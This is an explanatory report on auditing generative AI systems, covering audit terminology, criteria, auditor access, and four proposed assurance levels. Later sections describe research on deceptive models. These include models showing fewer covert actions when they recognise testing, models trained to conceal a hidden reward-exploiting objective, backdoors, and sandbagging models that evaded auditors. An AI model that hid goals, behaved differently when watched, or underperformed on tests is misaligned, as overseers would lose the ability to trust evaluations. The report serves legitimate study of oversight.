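# Auditing and assessing generative AI: proposed practices, responses to public consultations, and the measurement of compliance

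## What an audit of a generative AI system consists of

An audit is a structured check of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Auditors have long examined company accounts and workplace safety, and researchers, governments and some AI companies now want similar checks for generative AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images, code or sound. Users, and the insurers, regulators and firms that rely on these systems, mostly cannot inspect them. The companies that make them can, but have a commercial interest in selling them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. They doubt that publishing more information would be enough, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety-relevant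 details confidential, and outsiders would need experts to interpret what was published.

### The basic terms

An assessment is any organised judgement of a system's risks, behaviour or management, with or without fixed criteria. An evaluation is a narrower kind of exercise that tests what a model or product does, for instance by asking it a few thousand questions and scoring the answers. An auditor can use the score as evidence, but an audit also requires comparing it with a criterion and reporting the result. Assurance is the justified confidence that an audit gives to people who cannot check for themselves.

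Terminology varies across the field. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, found people using "auditing", "impact assessment", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and blames this ambiguity for mismatched expectations about what such work will deliver. Brundage and colleagues apply "evaluation" to companies as well as models, and use "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use "assurance" for a constructive review of both process and outcomes throughout a system's life, and "audit" for a more punitive check of outcomes, mostly after release. This distinction captures a real difference in tone, but it would exclude a company's safety procedures from the audit, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine those procedures.

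Audits are more clearly distinct from risk assessments. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who have audited hiring software, argue in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* that an audit has to reach a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. A risk assessment typically produces an open-ended result, such as a ranked list of possible harms.

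Auditors also sort their work by who does it, and there are two conflicting sets of terms for this. One comes from ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the current guidance from the international federation of standards bodies. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the people and firms that audit algorithms, sets out the other, which is common among AI researchers.

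| | Standards bodies | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First party | An organisation audits itself | A team inside the company audits its product |
| Second party | A customer or other interested party audits a supplier | A contractor audits the company that hired it |
| Third party | An outside body audits for certification, accreditation or a legal requirement | An independent body audits with no contract with the company |

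ISO classes a certification firm paid by the company it audits as a third party, but many AI researchers would call it a second party. This difference led to a dispute over pymetrics, a recruitment-software company that paid academics to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data, then marketed the published study as a "third-party audit". *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports that other researchers protested in an open letter because the company had funded the work and several of its employees were co-authors.

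Current usage is looser than either column. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) applies "third-party" to outside parties generally. A workable definition of a third party is one that does not build, sell or buy the system it assesses. The company may still pay the assessor. Lam and colleagues accept this, as in financial auditing, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest.

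### The five parts, and one claim taken through them

Any audit has an object, criteria, evidence, a procedure and a reported conclusion. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, uses a similar list for accountants. It includes a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report, plus a relationship among the practitioner who checks, the party responsible for the information, and the people who will use the report. The list omits procedure because accountants have separate, detailed standards for it. Lam and colleagues found no consensus on how to perform an AI audit, so an AI auditor has to state the procedure for each audit.

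After a US consultation in 2023, the federal telecommunications agency NTIA published *AI System Evaluations* (2024), which states that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limits and about the controls around it. Suppose, for example, that a company states on its safety page, "Our chatbot does not give self-harm instructions to teenagers", and asks an outside auditor to confirm it.

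The object of an audit is whatever the auditor examines. "Our chatbot" is too vague a description, because the company may run the same model in a phone app, on a website and in a paid interface for other developers, with different filters in each. It may also apply stricter settings to accounts with a stated age under eighteen. The auditor has to write down which of these the audit covers, in which version and on which dates. The auditor also has to decide whether the audit covers the company itself, including, for example, who reads reports of failures and who can delay a launch.

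A criterion is the claim, standard or legal duty against which the auditor compares the evidence. Here it starts as the company's own claim, which nobody can check as written. Lam and colleagues require criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit. The auditor must therefore decide whether "instructions" includes a passage in a short story or a frank answer to a worried friend. The auditor must also decide whether "teenager" means only the holder of a teen account or also a fifteen-year-old who uses a parent's login and mentions school. ICAEW's *The five elements* lists five qualities of suitable criteria: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. A criterion that counted only blunt requests in English would be easy to understand and apply consistently, but badly incomplete. If the company drafts the definitions,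 the criterion may also not be neutral, because narrow definitions make it easier for the claim to pass.

Evidence for this claim would include test conversations, records of past failures, descriptions of the filters and interviews with staff. Tests alone can establish only an upper limit on the failure rate. If the product fails in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent ones is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An auditor who runs 3,000 conversations without a failure can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. If teenagers hold a million such conversations a month, there could still be up to about a thousand failures a month. The calculation also holds only if the test conversations resemble the ones teenagers actually have, which the auditor can hardly know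 without the company's records. The confidence an audit can support depends heavily on such access, and Brundage and colleagues build it into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

The auditor can gather this evidence directly or check the company's own tests. For hiring software, Lam and colleagues prefer checking the company's tests, because it is cheaper on a large scale and an auditor who did not run the tests can judge their quality more impartially. They concede that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. For the self-harm claim, checking the company's tests seems weak on its own, because the company would choose the questions, which largely determine the result. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures.

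The procedure sets the order of work. Under ISO's guidance, the auditor makes first contact, checks that the audit is feasible, reviews documents, plans the work and holds an opening meeting. The auditor then collects and verifies information, reaches findings and conclusions, holds a closing meeting, reports and follows up. Bogen advises evaluators to define the acceptable range of results in advance. For the chatbot, this is the step most worth protecting, because an auditor who sees four failures before deciding how many are tolerable can choose a limit that lets the chatbot pass. The company should have a chance to correct factual errors in the draft report, but no say over its conclusion.

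The reported conclusion has to match the evidence. After 3,000 conversations without a failure, the auditor could report that a named version of the English-language app gave teen accounts no self-harm instructions, under the stated definition, and that the failure rate for conversations of this kind is probably below one in a thousand. The auditor could not confirm the company's "does not", because that claim allows no exceptions. Bogen asks auditors to disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have a finding lapse automatically once a key assumption behind it stops being true. Lam and colleagues want at least part of the result made public, which is not the norm because client confidentiality agreements often keep it private.

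### Why a chatbot is harder to audit than a hiring tool

Most early AI audits examined classifiers, which sort cases into categories or score them. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires independent bias audits of automated tools that employers use for hiring and promotion. Auditors collect the scores and compare how applicants from different groups fare. In 2016, ProPublica journalists did a similar analysis, from outside, of a program that scored criminal defendants on their likelihood of reoffending. They found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. They could count the errors because each defendant had one score, and later events showed whether it was right.

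A chatbot's output is prose of any length on any subject, and somebody has to read it and judge it against a standard. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues observed in *Auditing large language models* (2023) that people tend to agree on words such as "truthful" and "fair" but not on what they mean. What counts as hate speech or disinformation remains contested. Even where people agree on a definition, a test may not measure what they defined. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy & Technology still described it as notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

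A language model can refuse a question in one conversation and give a harmful reply to the same question in the next. This happens because the model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the product usually picks among the likely ones partly at random. A typical hiring classifier, by contrast, gives the same application the same score every time. An auditor therefore learns very little from asking a generative system a test question once. The auditor has to repeat the question, vary its wording and the conversation leading up to it, and report how often each kind of answer occurs.

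An auditor of a hiring tool knows what to test because the tool has one use. People use the same chatbot for homework, tax questions, programming and company late at night, and other firms build products on the underlying model. Mökander and colleagues stress that developers know little about these later uses, and that a model's performance on a specific task can be unpredictable even when its general performance is predictable. Finding no problems with homework questions is therefore poor evidence about the late-night conversations, which matter most to the self-harm claim.

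An audit's findings can go out of date because the product changes. A company can retrain the model, reword its standing instructions or loosen a filter, often without telling anyone outside the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they list shifts in users' behaviour as one of the causes. An audit of the teen settings in March may no longer describe the product accurately in April.

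The last difficulty is that a chatbot includes more than the model. It also has hidden instructions from the company, filters on inputs and outputs, and tools such as web search or a memory of earlier conversations. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the product's risk. The model may produce instructions that a filter would have blocked, or refuse a request that the finished product answers using a search result. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about a whole system from a part or a simplified version of it. They extend the point to the company, whose decisions about launches and staffing also create or reduce risk.

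Classifiers have some of these problems too. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) lists obstacles common to many AI systems, including models too complex to explain and developers who treat documentation as optional. Both problems are worse in generative products, because developers train them on enormous datasets and revise them quickly.

### Early history: 2020 and 2023

The first detailed procedures for AI audits predate public chatbots and are now mainly of historical interest. Journalists and academics had audited algorithms from outside, usually after release, when the harm was already done. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), whose authors mostly worked at Google, proposed that companies audit their own products before launch. Employees could see training data and unfinished models that outsiders could not. The procedure had five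 stages: scoping the product's purpose and possible harms, mapping the people and components involved, collecting documents, testing, and reflecting on the results. The criteria were the company's own published AI principles. Raji and colleagues thought the work should be "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". They borrowed from medical-device regulation the idea that a product's intended use determines how much scrutiny it needs. Their two imaginary test cases, a photo booth that detects smiles and a tool that screens for child abuse, each had a single intended use, which a general chatbot lacks.

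Mökander and colleagues took up that problem in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. They divided the audit into three layers. A governance audit examines the company that builds a language model, a model audit tests the model after its initial training and before release, and an application audit examines a product built on top of it. The findings from each layer inform the others. For example, an application auditor can use the limits found in a model to decide what to look for. They insisted on external auditors and on continuous monitoring after release. They also argued that checking compliance would not be enough on its own, partly because standards and regulations for language models did not yet exist. That premise is now dated, since the EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose models, came into effect in August 2024. Mökander and colleagues deliberately left open who should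 conduct the audits and how to make sure that anyone acted on the findings.

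## Choosing what to audit and against which standard

Before gathering evidence, an auditor has to choose what to examine and which standard to judge it against. These choices largely determine which problems the audit can find, so it matters who makes them. For example, two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same AI company and both be right, if one tested its chatbot and the other looked at how it protects its unreleased models.

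### The object: a model, a product or a company

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant for programmers and states that the assistant will not help anyone break into computer systems. An auditor could test the bare model, with the company's filters switched off. This would give a rough idea of how much help an attacker could get if the filters failed. But a customer could not judge from this test whether the assistant on sale is safe, because the product has filters and can also run code and retry failed attacks.

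Testing only the finished product shows how it behaves for customers, but not how much that behaviour depends on safeguards such as filters. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues for testing both with and without safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is not yet very capable, so testing the product doesn't show whether its safeguards would be good enough for a stronger successor. If the safeguards seem strong, testing the product alone doesn't show how much harm would follow if someone got around them. For example, a thief might copy the model and run it without filters, or an employee might misuse an unfiltered version inside the company.

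An audit of the company could cover both of those cases. The auditor would ask who can reach the model's files, what staff do with unreleased models and who can stop a launch. The auditor would learn little from the answers about how often the assistant on sale helps an attacker, since a company can follow careful procedures and still release a bad product. Kim and colleagues accept the common premise that a company's procedures shape how its systems behave, but do not try to prove a causal link.

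All three choices can miss what happens after a customer installs the product. A hospital might connect the assistant to patient records without the developer knowing. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University argues that even well-executed model evaluations are not enough to prevent harm in practice. It calls for risk assessments that cover the technical and organisational setting, and points out that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies developing the models.

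The auditor also has to decide how finely to break down a system's results. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier research had pooled a vendor's data and found minimal racial disparity. This study examined each position separately, in line with US employment law, and found that about 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithm disadvantaged Black applicants enough to count as "adverse impact" under that law. These were not generative systems, but an average of a chatbot's results over all languages, ages and subjects could easily conceal a serious failure in one of them.

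### The criterion: what a pass would mean

A company's own claims and policies are the easiest criteria to obtain. A pass against them shows only that the company kept its promises, which may be inadequate and which the company can change. In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments. The story drew on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, but the institute still urged it to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. An auditor who checked only against the current policy could pass conduct that an earlier version would have ruled out.

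Vague wording also makes a standard hard to audit against. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards in question, against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions, applied only if the model could also work autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. An auditor would have had to decide what it meant before checking whether OpenAI had complied. Google's framework also calls for judgement, because it commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 an update to one mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning,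 against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as a meaningful new capability.

The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. That would prevent some of these arguments, but only where someone can measure the relevant ability. OpenAI, for example, says it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy.

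A second possible criterion is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation runs its AI work. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, assign responsibilities, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. Certification shows that these routines exist and operate in the part of the organisation the certificate covers, but not that the products behave well. The standard sets no limit on how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice, so a certified company could in principle sell a chatbot that often does.

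The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, is looser. It is voluntary guidance published in 2023, and NIST has since drafted an update. It groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. These involve assigning responsibilities, working out where a system could cause harm, testing for those harms and acting on the results. A companion document from 2024, the generative AI profile, lists twelve risks that generative systems create or worsen, including false statements made with confidence and help with weapons, and suggests actions for each. Neither document has a pass mark. An auditor can use them as a criterion only by first choosing which actions to require, and a pass then shows that the company took those actions, but not whether they worked. A claim that a company is "aligned with the NIST framework" therefore means very little without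 a list of the required actions. Kim and colleagues class both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance mainly for internal use, which may explain why neither gives an outside auditor many requirements to check a product against.

The fourth option is a measurable outcome, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a defined set of conversations. Only this option directly tests what the system does. A pass shows that the system met the target under test conditions, but the target itself may be wrong. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recall an algorithm that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It used predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had historically gone to Black patients than to white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients with the same risk score were considerably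 sicker. Researchers estimated in 2019 that a closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who checked only how well the algorithm predicted costs might have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that auditors should also examine who set the objective and who benefits from it.

It seems best to combine criteria and report each result separately, because a single overall grade would let a company's good documentation offset its product's poor behaviour. For the programming assistant, an audit could measure the product's failure rate and check the company against a management standard and its own security commitments.

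### Two scopes for leading AI companies

Brundage and colleagues propose the widest scope, for companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the most capable ones. They want auditors to cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users or a system that pursues the wrong goal
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
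- "emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to AI or its role in self-harm

In each category, auditors would verify the company's claims and also judge its systems and practices against its stated policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. This partly solves the problem of weak promises, because a company could not pass just by promising little. But it works only if regulations and best practice are settled enough to audit against, and in much of this field they are still being developed.

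Brundage and colleagues propose auditing the whole company, which they divide into digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of the three. The audits would also cover models that the company uses internally and never releases, since these can cause harm too. An individual audit could focus on a particular area, provided that auditors between them cover all three parts.

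*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, has a much narrower scope. It covers severe harms, such as substantial help in making biological or chemical weapons, and explicitly excludes broader auditing, general performance and regulatory compliance. It describes the practices of the Forum's members and does not prescribe a standard. Members typically first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability and, if it has, whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough to go ahead. Outside assessors can help at either stage in three ways.

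The first is confirmation, where the assessor checks the developer's own work. The assessor might rerun tests, especially those with results that are surprising or close to a threshold. They might instead review the method, for instance by asking whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or just knowledge of microbiology. Or they might follow the developer's argument from the test results to the claim of safety, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. These checks catch different mistakes. Rerunning tests can expose errors in how the developer ran them, which a review of the method cannot.

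The second is robustness, where assessors test the developer's claims with methods they choose themselves, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. The third is supplementation, where they lend the developer expertise or staff. Supplementation may well improve safety, but it is closer to consultancy than auditing, because the assessor is no longer mainly checking a claim.

Under this scheme, developers set the thresholds and choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. An assessor could confirm that a model falls below the company's threshold for weapons risk while privately thinking the threshold is too high. The Forum's scope does have practical advantages. Specialists answer technical questions within their competence, and the Forum notes that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. It also acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes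 assessors' results difficult to compare, a problem that would probably get worse as the scope widened.

### A framework for both process and results

Kim and colleagues set five requirements for a third-party assurance framework. Assessors should examine both process and outcomes. They should cover every stage, from deciding whether the system is worth building to monitoring it in use, and consider everyone involved, including users and affected communities. The framework should give assessors clear instructions and lead to concrete recommendations. Finally, there should be empirical evidence that it is usable and effective.

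Kim and colleagues' prototype starts with a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. The assessor interviews these people using prepared questions, then grades the system against a "maturity matrix", a rubric of best practices for both process and outcomes. The prototype also includes a report template borrowed from business accounting. The grading criteria are therefore largely good practices that Kim and colleagues compiled themselves, as a first attempt at the standards the field lacks.

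The framework was tried on a tool that tags business documents in a large private company and on one that allocates housing assistance in a government agency. Six people with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance were also interviewed. The paper reports early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, works in different kinds of organisation and finds problems specific to each system. It also reports that assessors need flexibility in how they carry out an assessment, and that the timing of the assessment matters.

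This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. The research team ran both trials itself, so the trials provide little evidence of how well an outside firm would manage with the same materials. The experts could give only a shallower assessment of how usable and effective the framework seemed. Both tools had a single purpose, which makes them easier to assess than a general chatbot. Kim and colleagues call for longer and larger studies.

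### Broad or narrow

In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that a poorly designed system of assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, miss the most important ways in which risks arise, or protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of New York City's law on hiring-tool audits, which it thinks was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

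The same concern applies to advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports the Center's view that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. The Frontier Model Forum's scope fits that description. An assessor following it would have no reason to look at how a chatbot talks to teenagers about self-harm, or whether it gives worse advice to people with foreign names. Brundage and colleagues would include the conversations about self-harm under social phenomena. They have no separate category for the unequal advice, though an auditor could treat it as unintended behaviour.

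There are still serious reasons to keep an audit narrow. An auditor can give a definite answer to a specific question, and others can then challenge the method or repeat the test. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that sells audits, attributes the credibility of financial audits partly to a method that outsiders can see and challenge. Narrow audits are also cheaper, and expert assessors are scarce. A small team doing a broad audit may write a few pages on each of twenty risks and settle none of them, while the public hears that the company has "passed".

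Auditing the harms that are easiest to check can leave out worse ones. When advocates asked why the New York law did not require audits for disability discrimination, they were told it would be too hard to measure, according to an account in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025). If auditors follow that reasoning, a group can lose protection just because nobody has worked out how to measure the harm.

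An auditor can resolve much of the disagreement by treating breadth and precision as separate stages. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) arranges inquiries on a scale from exploratory, through structured and focused, to specific. An auditor could begin at the exploratory end, asking users and affected groups what goes wrong, and then write narrow, checkable criteria for the most serious harms. For harms that still have no good test, the auditor could use interviews and complaint records. The auditor could also list in the report whatever the audit left out, so that readers do not assume unexamined risks are small.

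## What auditors are allowed to see, and how much confidence it supports

After an auditor has decided what to audit and by what criterion, the company still holds most of the evidence. It may give the auditor only an ordinary user account, or it may open its files and let the auditor question its staff. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a company can grant in different amounts: access to the model, information about it, and time. The paper covers tests for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks, but the same distinctions apply when auditing a company's claim that its chatbot gives teenagers no self-harm instructions.

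### From a user account to the company's files

An auditor with an ordinary account can show that this claim is false by saving one conversation in which a teen account receives instructions. Showing that failures are rare takes thousands of conversations, which the product's message limits may not allow. The auditor also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, points out that the company can restrict the auditor's account. And because the product is already on sale, any failure the auditor finds may already have reached users.

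A programming interface, or API, lets the auditor send questions automatically and in bulk. It is most useful for an audit when access starts before release and the auditor can switch off the filters. The company can also provide earlier versions of the model, a "helpful-only" version that it has not trained to refuse, and the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. All of this is still black-box access, because the auditor only sends inputs and reads outputs. It allows the paired tests that FAR.AI recommends, with and without safeguards, and the chain of thought can help distinguish a refusal from a real inability. But an auditor cannot try every possible input, so if a model has a backdoor, meaning a trigger that switches on different behaviour, the auditor is unlikely to find the trigger by asking questions.

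Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued early on against relying on black-box tests, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum, arguing that it carries fewer risks than deeper access and gives results that reflect how the system would behave in practice.

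That last advantage has since become doubtful, because some models behave differently when they appear to recognise a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model, run jointly by OpenAI and Apollo, which tests models for deception. When the researchers removed passages about being tested from the model's reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An auditor with standard black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning, and reading it may not be enough. When Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos Preview model, it found signs of unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model wrote down. Apollo has an interest in wider access because it does this kind of work, but the Mythos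 figures come from the model's developer.

Partial access to internals, often called grey-box access, includes the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text, which can save a great deal of sampling. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 attempts, an auditor who only reads outputs needs about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. An auditor with access to the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by multiplying the probabilities of its successive fragments. This works only for wordings the auditor has thought of, and the same harmful advice can be worded in countless ways.

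Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen examples. If a few examples bring out a dangerous skill, the auditor has a better idea of what the model could do if misused. Full white-box access also lets the auditor read and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The auditor can then look for signs of behaviour that never appears in the output. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to produce the most accurate assessments, but in January 2026 they reported that no outside evaluator had yet piloted it on a closed model. Even this access would not show the auditor how the finished product treats actual teenagers.

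Training data helps an auditor guess what a model has learned. For the teen chatbot, the auditor could check whether the safety training included slang, or languages other than English. The auditor would still need to test the model, because nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from the data. Full internal test reports let an auditor check whether the company has described its own results fairly, or whether it ran five tests and published only the best one. If the company withholds the reports, the auditor may have to accept its assurance without evidence. Charnock and colleagues give the example of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, which received a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

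An auditor can use staff interviews, release checklists and meeting minutes to establish whether the company followed its own launch rules and whether anyone overrode an objection, but not how often the chatbot fails. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version of a model, shortly before release, miss risks from the company's own earlier use of the model and from weak internal controls. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. Anthropic has given METR staff this kind of access, and OpenAI has agreements with four embedded assessors.

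Auditors also need time to use their access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In 2025, outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. They also doubt that one kind of access can replace another. A backdoor, for instance, is very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the whole training dataset.

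### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. In the best-known "auditing game", from 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The language model exploited its reward model, a program that scores answers during training, and further training taught it to conceal this. Teams then investigated it with a range of auditing tools, without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. According to *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), successful teams identified it by inspecting features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into parts that people can interpret.

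This is good evidence that skilled people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to establish how often they would succeed. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent and built 56 target models, planting each of 14 behaviours with four combinations of training methods. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right, which is fairly generous.

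With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model raw text to continue, outside the usual chat format, while a helper model supplied many varied openings. Tools that used the model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession.

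The three best tools had the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or complete a reply that the auditor had begun. Consumer chatbots do not normally allow this, so an auditor would need a special interface rather than just a user account. The experiment suggests that companies should offer flexible black-box access as well as access to the model's internals, and that auditors should not assume the tools that reach furthest into the model work best.

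Later work in 2026 makes any single success rate look less reliable. *The Model Organism Lottery* compared four white-box techniques and found that their performance varied enormously with how the researchers had trained the target model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) used an auditing agent to look for biases planted in clinical models. Among models with a racial bias, one of the internal tools revealed more about the more accurate models (a correlation of 0.49). Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less about those that had kept more of their original chat quality (−0.40). *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether results on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones, and Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted ones may be easier to find. These auditing games are useful for comparing tools, but they can't yet show what share of hidden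 problems an audit of a commercial model would catch.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, in which auditors had to identify models that sandbag, meaning perform below their real ability on tests, without flagging models that were not sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which had learned to sandbag. After 160 person-hours of prompting the models and examining their internals, the auditors identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged the remaining three models.

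The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and reached two correct judgements out of five. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging. Fine-tuning therefore seems more useful for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try the method on every model and task, and Taylor and colleagues think that doing so would probably have exposed the second sandbagger.

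### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method in a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), meant to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI company. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column gives their forecasts from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
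| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API with several model versions and removable filters; some documents; key staff | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial internals; samples of logs and training data; safety files and decision records; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full internals of all models; training data; any process, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
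| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records, hardware and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests on one system, make a limited attempt to break its safeguards, and read what the company gives them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documentation. They largely trust the company's statements, so they would miss deliberate concealment and could miss staff ignoring the written procedures. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing through an API produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues admit that this would not count as an audit in some other fields.

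AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on direct evidence. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, examine its safeguards, and compare release checklists and escalation logs with what staff tell them. They also check that the model they are auditing is the one customers are using. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked test results. The auditors could then confirm, for example, that the company followed its release procedure for a particular launch. They still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

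At AAL-3, everything the company does is potentially in scope. Auditors continuously monitor its models and computing use and review major decisions as the company makes them, and someone other than the company funds their work. They should detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. Someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would still not rely on the result where the stakes were very high.

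In an AAL-4 audit, several independently chosen teams would inspect a company's systems, hardware and buildings on the assumption that it was trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea from arms control and suggest that such audits might one day verify an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety.

This would require technology that does not yet exist in usable form. The basic difficulty is that auditors have to know that nobody has left anything out. An employee could carry a copy of a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safety feature in seconds. Auditors would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power, and a "proof of training" to show that a declared training run used the computing attributed to it. One possible basis is zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove a statement about private data without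 revealing anything else, but they still require too much computation to be practical at this scale. Auditors would also need tamper-evident records across the company's infrastructure and ways to check the chips themselves, including destroying a sample of them to look for tampering.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for all the companies their proposal covers, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. One possible definition of that group is any company that has produced a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best at the time. The goal looks technically realistic. Charnock and colleagues, who use a separate three-step scale that covers only access, consider partial access to internals "clearly within reach" for leading companies.

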